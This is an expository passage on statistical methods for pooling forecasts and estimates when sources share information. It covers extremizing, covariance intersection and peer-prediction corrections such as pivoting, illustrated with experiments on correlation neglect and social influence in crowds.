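| One knows at least as much as the other | 0.0225 | 0 |
| Signals are independent given the state | between 0.0234 and 0.0255 | between 0.0225 and 0.0228 |

The zero is possible because a better-informed expert's forecasts are more spread out, so the pollster can identify that expert without knowing how any event turned out. This doesn't help with the two experts who each know one candidate's plans, since both always report 50%.

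### What any rule can guarantee over following a random expert

Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?*, study how to combine any number of experts' estimates of a quantity, such as the mayor's lead in points. They score a rule by the share of the possible reduction in squared error it achieves, relative to the prior estimate. A rule that only repeats the prior scores 0%, and one that matches an observer with all the evidence scores 100%.

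A pooling rule can guarantee some of the possible improvement only if we exclude cases like the two withdrawing candidates, in which evidence is worthless until someone combines it. One natural condition is that each expert's evidence adds less the more of the other evidence one already has. Choosing one of k experts at random then guarantees 1/k of the possible improvement, and no rule can guarantee more.

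Neyman and Roughgarden therefore use a stronger condition, which they call projective substitutes. It requires that when any group of experts predicts any other group's combined estimate, telling both groups what one more expert knows never makes the prediction less accurate. The table gives the guaranteed share of the possible improvement under this condition.

| Experts | Follow a random expert | Average the estimates | Limit for any rule that doesn't use the prior | Average, then extremize from the prior |
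|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50.0% | 70.6% | 70.6% | 76.0% |
| 3 | 33.3% | 52.0% | 55.6% | 59.6% |
| 5 | 20.0% | 33.6% | 36.0% | 41.2% |
| 7 | 14.3% | 24.8% | 26.5% | 31.4% |

Without the prior, no rule for k experts can guarantee more than 2/k − 1/k² (slightly less for two experts), which is less than twice what following a random expert guarantees. The plain average comes close to this limit. The shares fall as the group grows partly because they are measured against an observer who has all the experts' evidence, and that observer knows more with seven experts than with two. A falling share therefore doesn't mean that extra experts make the estimate worse.

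A pollster who knows the prior can guarantee more accuracy by extremizing, which means moving the average forecast further from the prior. The recommended factor is 1.29 for two experts and 1.42 for three, and it never exceeds √3, or about 1.73. Neyman and Roughgarden give the example of three models that forecast economic growth of 3.5%, 1.5% and −1%, when the historical average is 3%. The models average 1.33%, which is 1.67 points below the prior. Multiplying that gap by 1.42 widens it to about 2.4 points, so the extremized forecast is about 0.6%.

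The right factor depends on how much the experts' evidence overlaps. It is 5 if five experts have independent evidence about separate parts of a total, and 1 if they all have the same evidence. The best compromise is 1.67, which achieves 56% of the possible improvement in both cases.

These factors are for quantities and don't carry over directly to probabilities. With a prior of 50% and an average of 85%, a factor of 1.73 would give 111%. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* suggests a form of logarithmic pooling as a natural candidate for probabilities, but leaves open whether it has similar guarantees.

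### Assuming a limit on the correlation

A pollster who doesn't know the overlap may still be willing to assume that the correlation isn't extreme. In *Combining Forecasts in the Presence of Ambiguity over Correlation Structures*, Levy and Razin study people who understand each source on its own but are unsure how the sources are related. These people consider every correlation up to some limit, which gives them a range of predictions around the naive one. The published version states the limit in terms of pointwise mutual information, the logarithm of how many times more likely a combination of signals is than under independence.

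If correlation changes the probability of the observed signals by at most a factor of a, up or down, whichever candidate is ahead, then the correct odds are within a factor of a² of the naive odds. Suppose naive pooling gives odds of 16 to 1. With a = 2, the correct odds are between 4 to 1 and 64 to 1, so the probability is between 80% and 98.5%. With a = 4, the probability is between 50% and 99.6%.

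This works best for a few sources. In the earlier example of 101 voters who relied on one newspaper article, naive pooling gave odds of nearly 200 million to 1 when the correct odds were 4 to 1. A pollster would have needed a limit of about 7,000 to include the correct odds.

Levy and Razin (2021) point out that online communication may have made forecasts more correlated. According to Chen and colleagues, the 2021 paper's method finds the relationship between the sources that would make the observed forecasts most likely, then pools the forecasts based on that relationship. Satopää and colleagues estimated δ and λ in much the same way. The method produces a single answer rather than the range given by a limit on the correlation, but several very different relationships may fit the forecasts almost equally well.

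An organisation with detailed records can do without such assumptions. Tang and Zhang (2026), in *Algorithmic Expert Aggregation*, consider an aggregator who knows how often each kind of case occurs and what each expert says about it, but not the true probabilities. Suppose a hospital sees three equally common types of patient. One doctor gives types 1 and 2 a 30% chance of having a disease and type 3 a 70% chance. Another gives type 1 a 10% chance and the other two types 60%. If both doctors are calibrated, type 1's chance is 10% and types 1 and 2 average 30%, so type 2's chance is 50%. Averaging the doctors' estimates for type 2 would give 45%.

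Tang and Zhang ask when an aggregator can build a calibrated forecaster that is more informative than a chosen expert. They give an efficient method for finding one that can't be improved further, if the forecaster can choose at random between forecasts for the same type of case. If it must always give the same forecast for the same type, the problem is NP-hard (no known method is fast on all large cases), even with two experts.

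### Covariance intersection

Engineers have the same problem when robots or tracking stations exchange estimates of an object's position. A robot's own estimate may come back to it as part of another robot's. In 1997 Simon Julier and Jeffrey Uhlmann introduced covariance intersection, a method of combining two estimates safely when nobody knows how their errors are correlated. For estimates a and b with covariance matrices A and B, the combined estimate x and its stated covariance P are

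P⁻¹ = ωA⁻¹ + (1 − ω)B⁻¹  and  x = P[ωA⁻¹a + (1 − ω)B⁻¹b]

The user chooses ω between 0 and 1, often to minimize the sum of the variances in P. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes the method as a conservative alternative to treating the estimates as independent.

*Collaborative Bearing Estimation Using Set Membership Methods* (2023) explains why the method is safe. If we draw each estimate's uncertainty as an ellipse around the same point, the ellipse for the best combination under any known correlation lies inside the area where the two overlap. The ellipse for P always contains that area, so P never overstates the precision of the result. This holds only if A and B don't understate the original errors, so a pollster who combines two overconfident polls can still get an overconfident answer.

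For normal distributions, covariance intersection is the same as logarithmic pooling with weights that add up to one, so it too gives separate evidence less weight than it should.

Covariance intersection can overstate the variance of a combined estimate. *Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics* (2026) gives the example of two estimates of a single quantity, each with a variance of 1. If they were independent, combining them would reduce the variance to 0.5, but covariance intersection leaves it at 1. It would also leave it at 1 for a hundred independent polls with the same variance. According to *State Estimation* (2026), the results are pessimistic because the method treats all sources as totally correlated and can't use any independent information they contain.

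Covariance intersection is more useful when the sources are good at different things. Suppose half the town's voters live in the north and half in the south. One poll measures the mayor's lead with an error variance of 1 in the north and 4 in the south, and another poll does the reverse. Within each poll, the two errors are uncorrelated. For the town as a whole, either poll alone has a variance of 1.25. Covariance intersection with ω = ½ guarantees a variance of at most 0.8, whatever the correlation between the polls. Assuming independence gives the same estimate of the lead but a stated variance of 0.4, which could be half the true variance.

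The covariance stated by covariance intersection can be a looser bound on the true error than the guarantee requires. *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Robust Fusion and Kalman Filtering Under Unknown Correlations* (2016) compares covariance intersection with a rule designed for the worst correlation, and gives an example in which covariance intersection's bound is "very conservative".

### How much weight to give the worst case

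Few pollsters will meet two experts whose evidence is worthless separately but conclusive together. Rules that guard against such cases can be less accurate in ordinary ones, as covariance intersection is with independent polls. On the super-forecasters' questions, even a plain average of log odds, which uses no information about the overlap, did much better than the constant forecast.

However, the reports alone may not show whether a case is ordinary. In an example from Satopää and colleagues, someone draws a coin from a basket that contains one fair coin and one with two heads. Two people each see a toss come up heads, and each reports a two-thirds chance that the coin has two heads. The right pooled answer is two thirds if they saw the same toss and four fifths if they saw different tosses. Neither case is strange, and the two reports are the same in both, so they can't show which one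 occurred.

An organisation that asks the same people many similar questions can test several extremizing factors on past results and keep the one that would have scored best. A pollster with one election and a new group of voters has to rely on other knowledge, such as whether the voters work together or read the same newspaper. If that knowledge is poor, the choice depends partly on which mistake is worse. For the five forecasters who averaged 60%, the correct answer was 60% if they shared everything and 95.5% if they shared nothing. Under squared error, the penalty for confusing the two cases is the same in either direction. Under logarithmic scoring, where confident errors carry a heavier penalty, it is about 0.60 for wrongly answering 95.5% and about 0.35 for wrongly answering 60%, so the pollster should lean towards the average.

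In *Robust forecast aggregation via additional queries*, Frongillo, Monroe and colleagues (2025) argue that the pessimistic results reflect a real limit of pooling forecasts and don't depend on pathological examples. In their example, each person sees one common signal and one private signal, and the quantity to estimate is the sum of all the signals, which are independent and have equal variance. With 100 people, someone who saw every signal would know the quantity exactly, but a pollster who knows the set-up and sees only the 100 forecasts can explain only about 4% of its variance.

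The average forecast is the common signal plus a hundredth of the sum of the private ones, so almost all of its variation comes from the common signal. To recover the total of the common signal and all the private ones, the pollster would have to add up the forecasts and subtract the common signal 99 times, which is the same correction as for the four voters who had read the article. The pollster can't estimate the common signal accurately enough for this from the forecasts alone, but could do so by asking one of the 100 people one extra question.

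## Asking sources to predict each other's answers

The extra question asks each person for a peer prediction, which is a guess at what someone else will answer. People know the shared information but not what others have privately seen, so their predictions stay closer to the shared information than their own answers do. The gap between the average answer and the average prediction therefore shows which way shared information is pulling the answers. Palley (2016), in *Eliciting and Aggregating Forecasts When Information is Shared*, proposed using this gap to correct the average, a method he called pivoting. Palley and Soll (2019) developed it further in *Extracting the Wisdom of Crowds When Information is Shared*.

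### What the gap measures

Suppose the pollster asks each voter to estimate the mayor's share of the vote, and then to guess the average of everyone else's estimates. The information shared by the whole town, including the article, points to 40%, but her true share is 60%. Each voter also has private evidence, which varies from person to person but is right on average. Voters give their private evidence the same weight as the shared information.

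A voter whose private evidence points to 70% averages it with the shared 40% and answers 55%. She expects the other voters to combine the same 40% with their own private evidence. Her best guess at the average of that evidence is her own estimate of the truth, 55%. She therefore predicts that their average answer will be 47.5%, halfway between 40% and 55%.

In a large crowd like this, the answers average 50% and the predictions average 45%. To see what the difference means, write s for the estimate that the shared information supports, θ for the truth and w for the weight on private evidence. The average answer f and the average prediction g are

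f = (1 − w)s + wθ  and  g = (1 − w)s + wf

Subtracting the second from the first gives f − g = w(θ − f). The gap is a fraction w of the average answer's error, so

θ = f + (f − g)/w

Here the gap is 5 points and w is one half, so the full correction is 10 points and the answer is 60%. If only a proportion p of the voters have private evidence and everyone knows p, the same formula holds with pw in place of w.

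In a smaller group, the shared information should still get some weight, because the errors in the private evidence don't average out completely. With ten of these voters, the ideal weight for the shared information is one eleventh, but a plain average of the answers gives it one half.

### How far to pivot

The pollster can calculate the gap but usually doesn't know p or w. If the pollster guesses too low, the correction will be too large. For example, a pollster who thought w was one quarter would add 20 points and arrive at 70%. Palley and Soll's minimal pivot avoids the guess by adding the gap once, which gives 55%. This is the smallest correction the model allows, since pw can't exceed one.

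In *Neutral Pivoting*, Rilling (2024) recommends adding the gap twice, which makes the estimate 3f − 2g. In the example, this neutral pivot gives exactly 60%, because pw happens to be one half. More generally, if the average answer has an error of E, the gap is pw × E, and adding it k times leaves an error of (1 − k × pw)E. The table shows how much of the original error remains. A negative figure means the estimate has overshot the truth.

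| pw | Gap added once | Gap added twice | Gap added three times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 80% | 70% |
| 0.25 | 75% | 50% | 25% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0% | −50% |
| 0.75 | 25% | −50% | −125% |
| 0.9 | 10% | −80% | −170% |

Adding twice the gap does not increase the error, whatever the make-up of the crowd. Adding any larger multiple increases the error for crowds in which nearly everyone has strong private evidence. Rilling proves this for large crowds and allows for random mistakes in people's answers and predictions, which average out as the crowd grows.

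The neutral pivot beats the minimal pivot whenever pw is below two thirds. Rilling calculates that this has a probability of about 94% if p and w are independent and equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. This assumption expresses ignorance about the crowd, so the 94% does not measure how often real crowds meet the condition.

In small groups, the neutral pivot can make the estimate less accurate because it magnifies chance variation in the answers. When w is one half and everyone has private evidence, it doubles the random error in the average. This matters little with a hundred people, but Rilling found that the method performed poorly with about five.

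### Using each person's pair of answers

Pivoting uses only two averages, but the pollster has a pair of numbers from every voter. *Boosting the Wisdom of Crowds Within a Single Judgment Problem* (Palley and Satopää, 2023) uses these pairs to calculate a weighted average of the answers. Its method, knowledge weighting, finds weights that make the weighted average prediction match the actual average answer, then applies them to the answers. In the example, each voter's prediction is 20 points plus half her answer, so weights that raise the average prediction to 50% also raise the average answer to 60%. The pollster doesn't need to know w.

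One strange answer can greatly change these weights. In an example on CRAN, an archive of statistical software, six people's estimates average 230 and the knowledge-weighted estimate is 329. Adding a seventh person who answers 1,000 raises the plain average to 340 and the knowledge-weighted estimate to 630. The software can measure how far each person moves the result and drop anyone whose influence is unusually large, which returns the knowledge-weighted estimate to 329.

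*Extracting the collective wisdom in probabilistic judgments* (Peker, 2022) introduces the surprising overshoot method, which counts how many predictions are above the average answer. In the example, a voter predicts more than 50% only if her own answer is above the true value, 60%. So if 20% of voters predict more than 50%, 20% of the answers are above the truth, and the pollster should take the answer that is higher than 80% of the others. This works for any w. The estimate always lies within the range of the answers, which prevents extreme corrections, but the method can't reach a truth outside that range.

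Martinie, Wilkening and Howe (2020), in *Using meta-predictions to identify experts in the crowd when past performance is unknown*, give more weight to people whose answers differ more from their predictions of others' answers. Better-informed people tend to show larger differences, but not always. For example, if a voter predicts that others will answer 40% and her private evidence also points to 40%, she will give that same answer and get no weight, however good her evidence is.

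### Results on twelve datasets

Rilling tested these methods, apart from the last, on twelve datasets in which people had given both an answer and a peer prediction. Satopää and Palley (2022), in *Calculate the Knowledge-Weighted Estimate*, describe how most of the data were collected:

- **Calories:** Participants estimated the calories in 36 pictured restaurant meals.
- **Groceries:** Volunteers passing through a student union estimated the prices of ten bundles of groceries.
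- **Coins:** Participants estimated how many heads a biased coin would produce in 100 flips. Everyone saw one sample of flips. In the first version, everyone also saw a private sample. In the second, only some people did. In the third, some people saw an extra sample, but it was the same one for all of them.
- **Trivia:** Participants gave the probability that school science statements were true, with 100 statements at each of five levels of difficulty. An easy one was "Omnivores only eat meat".
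- **Basketball:** Participants predicted the winners of 24 games in the round of 16 of a US college tournament and 96 in the round of 64.

The table gives root mean squared errors, which measure how far estimates typically are from the true values. For trivia and basketball, always answering 50% would give an error of 0.5.

| Dataset | Average | Minimal pivot | Knowledge weighting | Surprising overshoot | Neutral pivot | Reduction from neutral pivot |
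|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calories | 419 | 399 | 394 | 403 | 382 | 9% |
| Groceries (dollars) | 8.90 | 8.32 | 8.17 | 8.29 | 7.79 | 13% |
| Coins, all have private samples | 7.53 | 5.34 | 5.28 | 5.28 | 5.29 | 30% |
| Coins, some have private samples | 12.77 | 10.74 | 10.03 | 9.92 | 9.36 | 27% |
| Coins, some share an extra sample | 9.30 | 8.53 | 8.67 | 8.09 | 8.54 | 8% |
| Trivia, level 1 (easiest) | 0.319 | 0.274 | 0.260 | 0.236 | 0.238 | 25% |
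| Trivia, level 2 | 0.385 | 0.343 | 0.326 | 0.310 | 0.308 | 20% |
| Trivia, level 3 | 0.428 | 0.394 | 0.377 | 0.373 | 0.364 | 15% |
| Trivia, level 4 | 0.459 | 0.439 | 0.430 | 0.433 | 0.423 | 8% |
| Trivia, level 5 | 0.460 | 0.440 | 0.431 | 0.440 | 0.422 | 8% |
| Basketball, round of 16 | 0.436 | 0.429 | 0.424 | 0.438 | 0.423 | 3% |
| Basketball, round of 64 | 0.434 | 0.431 | 0.430 | 0.428 | 0.431 | 1% |

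The neutral pivot beat the average on all twelve datasets and had the lowest error of any method on eight. It reduced error substantially on coins and easy trivia, but negligibly on basketball. Rilling calculated in hindsight which multiple of the gap would have worked best for each dataset. For the round of 64 it was 1.6, which still left an error of 0.431. The gap therefore contained almost no information about who would win. People who follow basketball have mostly seen the same results and rankings, so there may have been little private evidence to recover.

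The best multiple was above two on nine datasets and above five on six of those, which suggests that the neutral pivot usually adjusts too little. For groceries it was 7.8, but based on only ten bundles. In the calorie data, the best multiple of 5.7 would still have left 84% of the average's error, so most of that error has some other cause.

Part of the gain on trivia may not come from peer predictions. When most people lean towards the right answer, any method that moves the average away from 50% will improve it, and Rilling didn't include an ordinary extremized average for comparison. The coin results are better evidence for peer predictions, because Palley and Soll found that minimal pivoting helped most when a coin was close to fair, whereas extremizing helps most when the true probability is close to 0 or 1.

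Peker found that surprising overshoot helped most when people disagreed. The test scored forecasts out of 100 and included the same 500 trivia statements. On the 10% of statements where answers varied most, the method scored 11 to 14 points higher than the average, compared with about one point higher on the 10% where they varied least. For coins, it had the lowest average error in groups of more than 30, though its small lead over minimal pivoting and knowledge weighting could be due to chance.

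### The surprisingly popular answer

Sometimes people choose between answers instead of giving a number. In *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) argue that voting favours widely shared, shallow information over specialised knowledge. They propose asking people which answer is right and how many others will agree, then choosing the answer that is more popular than people predicted.

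*Does the “surprisingly popular” method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?* gives the example of whether Los Angeles is west of Reno, Nevada. Most people think it is, but Reno is further west. Those who know this often know that most people get it wrong. Suppose 60% say Los Angeles and expect 90% to agree with them, while the other 40% say Reno and expect only 30% to agree. On average, people predict that 18% will say Reno, but 40% actually do, so Reno is the surprisingly popular answer.

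The same reasoning can work when nobody knows the answer for certain. Suppose that, because of what they have read, 70% of voters say the mayor is ahead when she is, and 55% say so when she is behind. A majority vote would put her ahead in both cases. Voters know both percentages but not which applies, so each predicts something in between, and the average prediction is about 62%. If 55% say she is ahead, which is fewer than predicted, the pollster can conclude that she is behind.

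The pollster needs a large sample to tell 55% from 62%. With 100 voters, chance alone would produce the wrong conclusion about 6% or 7% of the time. The voters also need a good idea of how many people would say "ahead" in each case, which is hard to estimate for an election. Researchers have used the method mostly for factual questions and rarely for future events.

### Asking about particular people

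Frongillo and colleagues study what an aggregator can learn by also asking one person to predict another's answer. In their example, 100 people each see a common signal and a private one. The person asked knows the common signal, and her best guess for the other person's private signal is zero because it is as likely to be positive as negative. Her prediction therefore equals the common signal, and subtracting it 99 times from the sum of the answers gives the exact total of all the signals.

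No pivot is necessary here because the private signals are unrelated parts of a total. But when voters estimate the mayor's vote share, all their private evidence concerns the same number. A voter with favourable evidence therefore expects others' evidence to be favourable too, so her prediction of their answers mixes shared and private information.

The perfect result also depends on a perfect prediction. If each signal has a standard deviation of 1, an error of 0.1 in the prediction becomes an error of 9.9 in the estimate, about as large as the quantity itself typically is. Averaging predictions from all 100 people would reduce the error to about 1 if their mistakes were independent.

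Frongillo and colleagues then allow any group of people to share a signal, as long as the signals are independent. They prove that one question per person is enough to recover everything the group knows. The first person gives an estimate. Each later person, without seeing the earlier answers, says how much they expect the truth to differ from the total of those answers.

For example, suppose Alice, Bob and Carol have all read an article that lowers the mayor's expected lead by 2 points. Alice alone has evidence worth +3, Bob and Carol share evidence worth +4, and Carol alone has evidence worth +1. Alice answers 1. Bob expects a lead of 2 and expects Alice to have said −2, so he answers with the difference, 4. Carol expects a lead of 3, and expects Alice to have said −2 and Bob 4, so she answers 1. The three answers add up to 6, the correct total, with each piece of evidence counted once.

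If the aggregator can ask a group of n people only d questions, the best method leaves a fraction 1 − d/n of the variance unexplained in the worst case. With 50 questions and 100 people, that is half the variance. The worst case occurs when all the evidence is private, because the aggregator then learns nothing about the people it doesn't ask.

In a group of 100, the last person in line would have to reason about 99 other people. Frongillo and colleagues therefore also limit how many people's beliefs a question can involve, while allowing any number of questions. A question involves two people if Bob predicts what Alice will say, and three if Carol predicts what Bob will say about Alice. The table applies their formula to a group of 100.

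| People whose beliefs a question can involve | Share of variance left unexplained, at most |
|---|---|
| 1 | 96% |
| 2 | 85% |
| 5 | 42% |
| 10 | 7% |
| 20 | 0.1% |

The guarantee improves quickly once the limit passes 10, the square root of the group's size here. But few people could say what one person thinks a second thinks a third thinks, let alone extend the chain to ten people. The method behind these figures also asks about every possible subgroup up to the limit, which means 5,050 questions for a limit of two and about 79 million for a limit of five. These are worst-case guarantees, though, and in the example with one common signal, a single question about one other person was enough.

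### When people misjudge what others know

All these methods require people to know roughly what others know. This requirement matters a great deal in the earlier example, where voter 1 told six others that the challenger was ahead. All six ended up at 50%, so a pollster who couldn't reach her couldn't tell whether her signal was wrong or theirs were.

The pollster could resolve this by asking each of the six to predict the others' average answer. Each knows that the others heard the same bad news about the mayor. To her, another listener is equally likely to have a signal that favours the mayor, and report 50%, or one that favours the challenger, and report 6%, so she predicts an average of 28%. If voter 1 had favoured the mayor instead, she would have predicted 72%, so the pollster can work out what voter 1 said without polling her. Counting the pollster's own signal, which also favoured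 the challenger, there are six signals for the mayor and two against, which gives the correct answer of 99.6%.

Now suppose each of the six thinks voter 1 spoke only to her. She expects the others to report their own signals, with 80% and 20% equally likely, so she predicts 50%. The gap between the predictions and the answers is zero, so the pollster learns nothing new.

The method does worse when people mistake shared information for private evidence. Suppose everyone in town has heard the same rumour that the mayor has 60% of the vote, but each voter believes that the others have separate evidence. The other shared information still points to 40% and deserves equal weight. Everyone then answers 50% and predicts 45%, the same averages as in the first example. The neutral pivot again gives 60%, but this time the right answer from the town's evidence is 50%. Rilling's guarantee doesn't cover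 this case, because it assumes that the private evidence really is separate. The pollster might notice that all the answers are identical, but they would differ if voters also had a little evidence of their own.

The opposite mistake only makes the second question useless. A voter who wrongly assumes that everyone has seen her private evidence predicts that the others will answer as she does. If all voters do this, the gap is zero and the pollster is left with the plain average.

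Pivoting can still help when several people share one extra source, if they know they share it. Suppose half the town has read a second article, which points to 60%. These readers answer 50% and the rest answer 40%, for an average of 45%. The readers know how many others have read the article, so they predict an average answer of 45%, while the rest predict 40%. The average prediction is 42.5%, and the neutral pivot gives 50%, the same as the readers' own answer. If the readers had assumed that the others' evidence was separate from their own, the neutral pivot would have given 52.5%.

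No correction can remove an error in the second article itself, however many people have read it. This probably explains the smaller gains in the version of the coin experiment where some people shared an extra sample. The neutral pivot reduced the error there by 8%, which was not statistically significant, compared with 27% and 30% in the other two versions. Peker left the shared-sample version out of the main analysis because it breaks the method's assumptions, but found that surprising overshoot did no worse on it than the other methods.

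People can allow for what others know when an experimenter makes that knowledge obvious. In *Incentives for self-extremized expert judgments to alleviate the shared-information problem* (2022), Peker paid participants for the accuracy of their group's average instead of their own answer. Suppose four members of a group know only a shared sample that points to 40 heads, and a fifth also has an equally large private sample that points to 60. Her best estimate is 50, but she has to answer 90 to bring the group's average to 50. In one experiment, each participant was grouped with computer-generated members who used only the shared sample. On average, participants moved their answers towards their private evidence.

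Those participants knew which flips the rest of the group had seen, but a voter who heard about the donations from a neighbour may not know whether the neighbour told one person or fifty. If the pollster can find the neighbour, polling them directly is safer than relying on the voter's guess.

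## Experiments on people who see each other's answers

Unlike pollsters in a real town, experimenters can control what people see and hear. This lets them check whether people allow for repetition when several reports share a source, and whether a group's pooled estimate gets better or worse once its members have seen each other's answers.

### Reports that share a known source

In *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, Enke and Zimmermann (2019) asked participants, mostly students in Bonn, to estimate how many items were in each of ten imaginary containers, and paid them more for closer estimates. For each container, four computers, A to D, produced independent and equally accurate estimates. A control group saw all four. The others saw A's estimate and three reports from "intermediaries", each of which averaged A's estimate with one of the other three. Both groups had the same information,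 because people who saw the averages could use A's estimate to work out the other three and so correct for the repetition.

For one container, the computers' estimates were 12, 9, 10 and 0, so the best answer was their average, 7.75. People who received the overlapping reports saw 12, 10.5, 11 and 6. Doubling 10.5 and subtracting 12 recovers B's estimate of 9, and the same step works for C and D. Averaging the four visible numbers gives 9.9, because A's estimate has a weight of five eighths and each of the others one eighth. That average is as precise as an equally weighted average of about 2.3 independent estimates, instead of four. The median answer in this group was 9.2, compared with 8 in the control group.

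Enke and Zimmermann score each answer so that the correct answer gets 0 and the plain average of the visible numbers gets 1. The table gives the typical participant's score in several versions of the task.

| Version | Participants | Median score |
|---|---|---|
| Four separate estimates (control) | 47 | 0.05 |
| Overlapping reports | 47 | 0.68 |
| Overlapping reports, triple the payment | 47 | 0.65 |
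| Overlapping reports, simpler task | 47 | 0.00 |
| Overlapping reports, hint to think about the intermediaries | 46 | 0.09 |
| Overlapping reports, advice to work out the computers' own estimates | 47 | 0.00 |
| Separate estimates, three of them multiplied by 1.5 | 46 | 0.00 |

Raising the maximum payment from 10 to 30 euros made almost no difference. Telling participants to "think carefully about what the intermediaries do" removed most of the error, even though this hint gave no method of calculation. Participants also had no trouble undoing a multiplication by 1.5. Most of them could evidently do the arithmetic but had not noticed that A's estimate was reaching them four times.

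The estimated share of people who ignored the overlap depends on how many types they are sorted into. Enke and Zimmermann fitted a model that sorts people by type to the 94 who saw overlapping reports at either level of payment. With two types, 17% answered almost correctly and the other 83% had an average score of 0.79. With three types, which fit somewhat better, 14% were almost correct, 69% scored 0.83 on average, and 17% were so erratic that their average of 0.56 means little.

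These participants had a much easier task than voters do. They had a diagram of who had heard from whom, which voters lack, and Enke and Zimmermann let participants start only after they had correctly calculated an intermediary's report from example estimates. Still, the effect of the hint is encouraging for a pollster who wants people's views based on their private evidence alone. Reminding voters that several of their friends may have heard the same story from one person might be enough to make many of them allow for the repetition.

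In a 2013 version of the paper, Enke and Zimmermann also found the bias with more familiar material. They asked people to forecast German economic growth from two newspaper articles that reported forecasts from two research institutes. One forecast was related to the other, and participants made too little allowance for this.

Trading didn't correct the bias. Enke and Zimmermann put 288 people into markets of four buyers and four sellers, who traded assets worth the number of items in each container. In nine of the ten rounds, median prices in the markets with overlapping reports differed from those in the control markets in the direction expected from double counting. The more traders neglected the overlap, the less they earned. Their estimates didn't improve, even though they learned the true value after every round and could watch better-informed people trade. They could see how far off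 they had been but not why, and A's estimate was too high in some rounds and too low in others.

People also neglect why they hear some opinions and not others. In *On the Formation and Economic Implications of Subjective Beliefs and Individual Preferences*, Enke (2016) describes an experiment in which participants' earlier decisions determined what information they saw next. Participants either allowed fully for this selection or, as many did, treated the information as representative. Showing them dissenting views did not bring the two groups together. A voter who mostly talks to people who agree with her may therefore count their shared evidence repeatedly and also forget why she hears so little of the other side.

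### Repeated guesses in networks

Enke and Zimmermann's intermediaries were computers that followed a known rule. In a real conversation, people also have to guess how others reason. Chandrasekhar, Larreguy and Xandri (2020), in *Testing Models of Social Learning on Networks*, studied this with 665 villagers in India and 350 university students in Mexico. Each participant belonged to a network of seven and received a private signal about which of two states was true. Participants then guessed the state repeatedly, seeing their neighbours' previous guesses each time.

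Chandrasekhar and colleagues assumed that some people update by Bayes's rule, while others follow the majority of the guesses they saw in the previous round. They estimated that 10% of the villagers and 50% of the students were Bayesian. The majority-followers behave much like people with persuasion bias, since they treat a neighbour's tenth guess as if it contained as much new information as the first.

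When people follow the majority, a small group can stay wrong forever. Suppose three friends all listen to each other, and each also listens to one outsider. If all three start out wrong, each sees three wrong guesses (including their own) and at most one right one, so none of them ever changes. With signals that are right five times in seven, this happens to a given trio about 2% of the time. In a town of 1,000 people made up of such trios, about eight trios would be stuck, however good the evidence in the rest of the town.

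The 10% and 50% figures are estimates of how well two simple rules describe people, and a model with other rules could divide people differently. The gap between the two groups is still a reason not to assume that results from students apply to voters. Results from other network experiments are less clear. Enke and Zimmermann describe the results of an earlier test of persuasion bias, by Corazzini and colleagues, as mixed.

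Krishnamurthy and Hoiles looked for double counting in the simplest network, a pair of people. Psychologists at the University of British Columbia had run 1,658 trials with 36 students. In each trial, two students judged which of two grids of circles had the larger average diameter. The true difference was between 4% and 8%. The students took turns answering, and each saw the other's last answer before giving their own. The trial ended when neither student had changed their answer for three rounds. The two students ended in agreement in 66% of the trials.

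Krishnamurthy and Hoiles found that double counting was possible in 79% of the trials, because a student saw an answer that may have been influenced by her own earlier answer. In 21% of all trials, this sequence occurred and at least one student changed their answer.

Neither number shows that anyone counted evidence twice. Students took turns and always saw the last answer, so such sequences were hard to avoid. A student who changed her answer may have looked at the circles again or given her partner's judgement the weight it deserved. Krishnamurthy and Hoiles acknowledge that nobody recorded what the students privately perceived, so they "cannot claim with certainty" that double counting changed anyone's answer. Yet they later write that these patterns cause people to change their answers, which the data can't establish. A better test would compare these students with others whose partners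 had answered without seeing the first student's guess.

### How influence can improve every answer except the average

Even if people are bad at allowing for repetition, seeing other people's answers may still help them. Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, asked 144 students in Zurich factual questions, such as the population density of Switzerland or the number of certain crimes committed there. The students answered each question five times. Between answers, some saw the average of the other estimates in their group of twelve, some saw all of those estimates, and a control group saw none.

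The students who saw other estimates gave increasingly similar answers and became more confident, but their collective estimate didn't become more accurate. The true value often ended up near the edge of the range of answers or outside it.

Some arithmetic explains how this can happen. For any set of estimates,

average squared error of the individuals = squared error of their average + variance of the estimates

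Suppose five voters put the mayor's lead at 0, 2, 4, 8 and 11 points, and the true lead is 6. Their average is 5, which has a squared error of 1, and the variance is 16, so the average squared error of the individuals is 17. If everyone moves halfway towards the average, the variance falls to 4 and the individuals' average squared error falls to 5. The voters are now much closer to the truth on average, but the average of their answers is still 5. If they move nine tenths of the way, all their answers lie between 4.5 and 5.6, and a pollster who uses that range to judge the uncertainty will rule out the true value.

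Larger experiments have confirmed that estimates converge. Jayles, Sire and Kurvers (2021), in *Crowd control*, put 216 students into groups of twelve and asked each 36 questions about large quantities. The students answered once alone and once after seeing one to eleven other estimates. The second answers were less spread out and, on average, closer to the truth, regardless of how many estimates the students saw or how the experimenters chose them.

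The format of the information seems to have little effect on how much it improves accuracy. In a companion experiment, reported in *Impact of sharing full versus averaged social information on social influence*, Jayles, Sire and Kurvers (2021) showed some groups a list of other people's estimates and others only the average of that list. People followed an average more than a list, and followed it more when it summarised more estimates, but their accuracy improved by about the same amount whether they saw the list or the average.

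### Who changes their mind

The average moves only if some people revise their answers more than others. Suppose each voter i moves a fraction aᵢ of the way from their own answer xᵢ to the group's average. Then

new average = old average − Cov(a, x)

If everyone moves by the same fraction, the covariance is zero and the average does not change. If people with low answers move by a larger fraction than people with high ones, the covariance is negative and the average rises.

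Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017), in *Network dynamics of social influence in the wisdom of crowds*, found that the people who revised their estimates least tended to be the most accurate. They recruited 1,360 people online for estimation tasks such as judging the number of calories in a meal from a photograph. Each person gave an estimate alone and then revised it twice. In the decentralized groups, everyone had the same number of contacts and saw the average of those contacts' estimates. Both the collective estimates of these groups and their members' individual estimates became more accurate.

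In the example of five voters, suppose the two with the best answers, 4 and 8, don't revise, while the other three move halfway to the average. The new answers are 2.5, 3.5, 4, 8 and 8, which average 5.2, closer to the true lead of 6. The improvement is small and depends on who doesn't revise. If the voter who said 0 had been the only one not to revise, perhaps because he believed a false rumour, the average would have fallen to 4.5.

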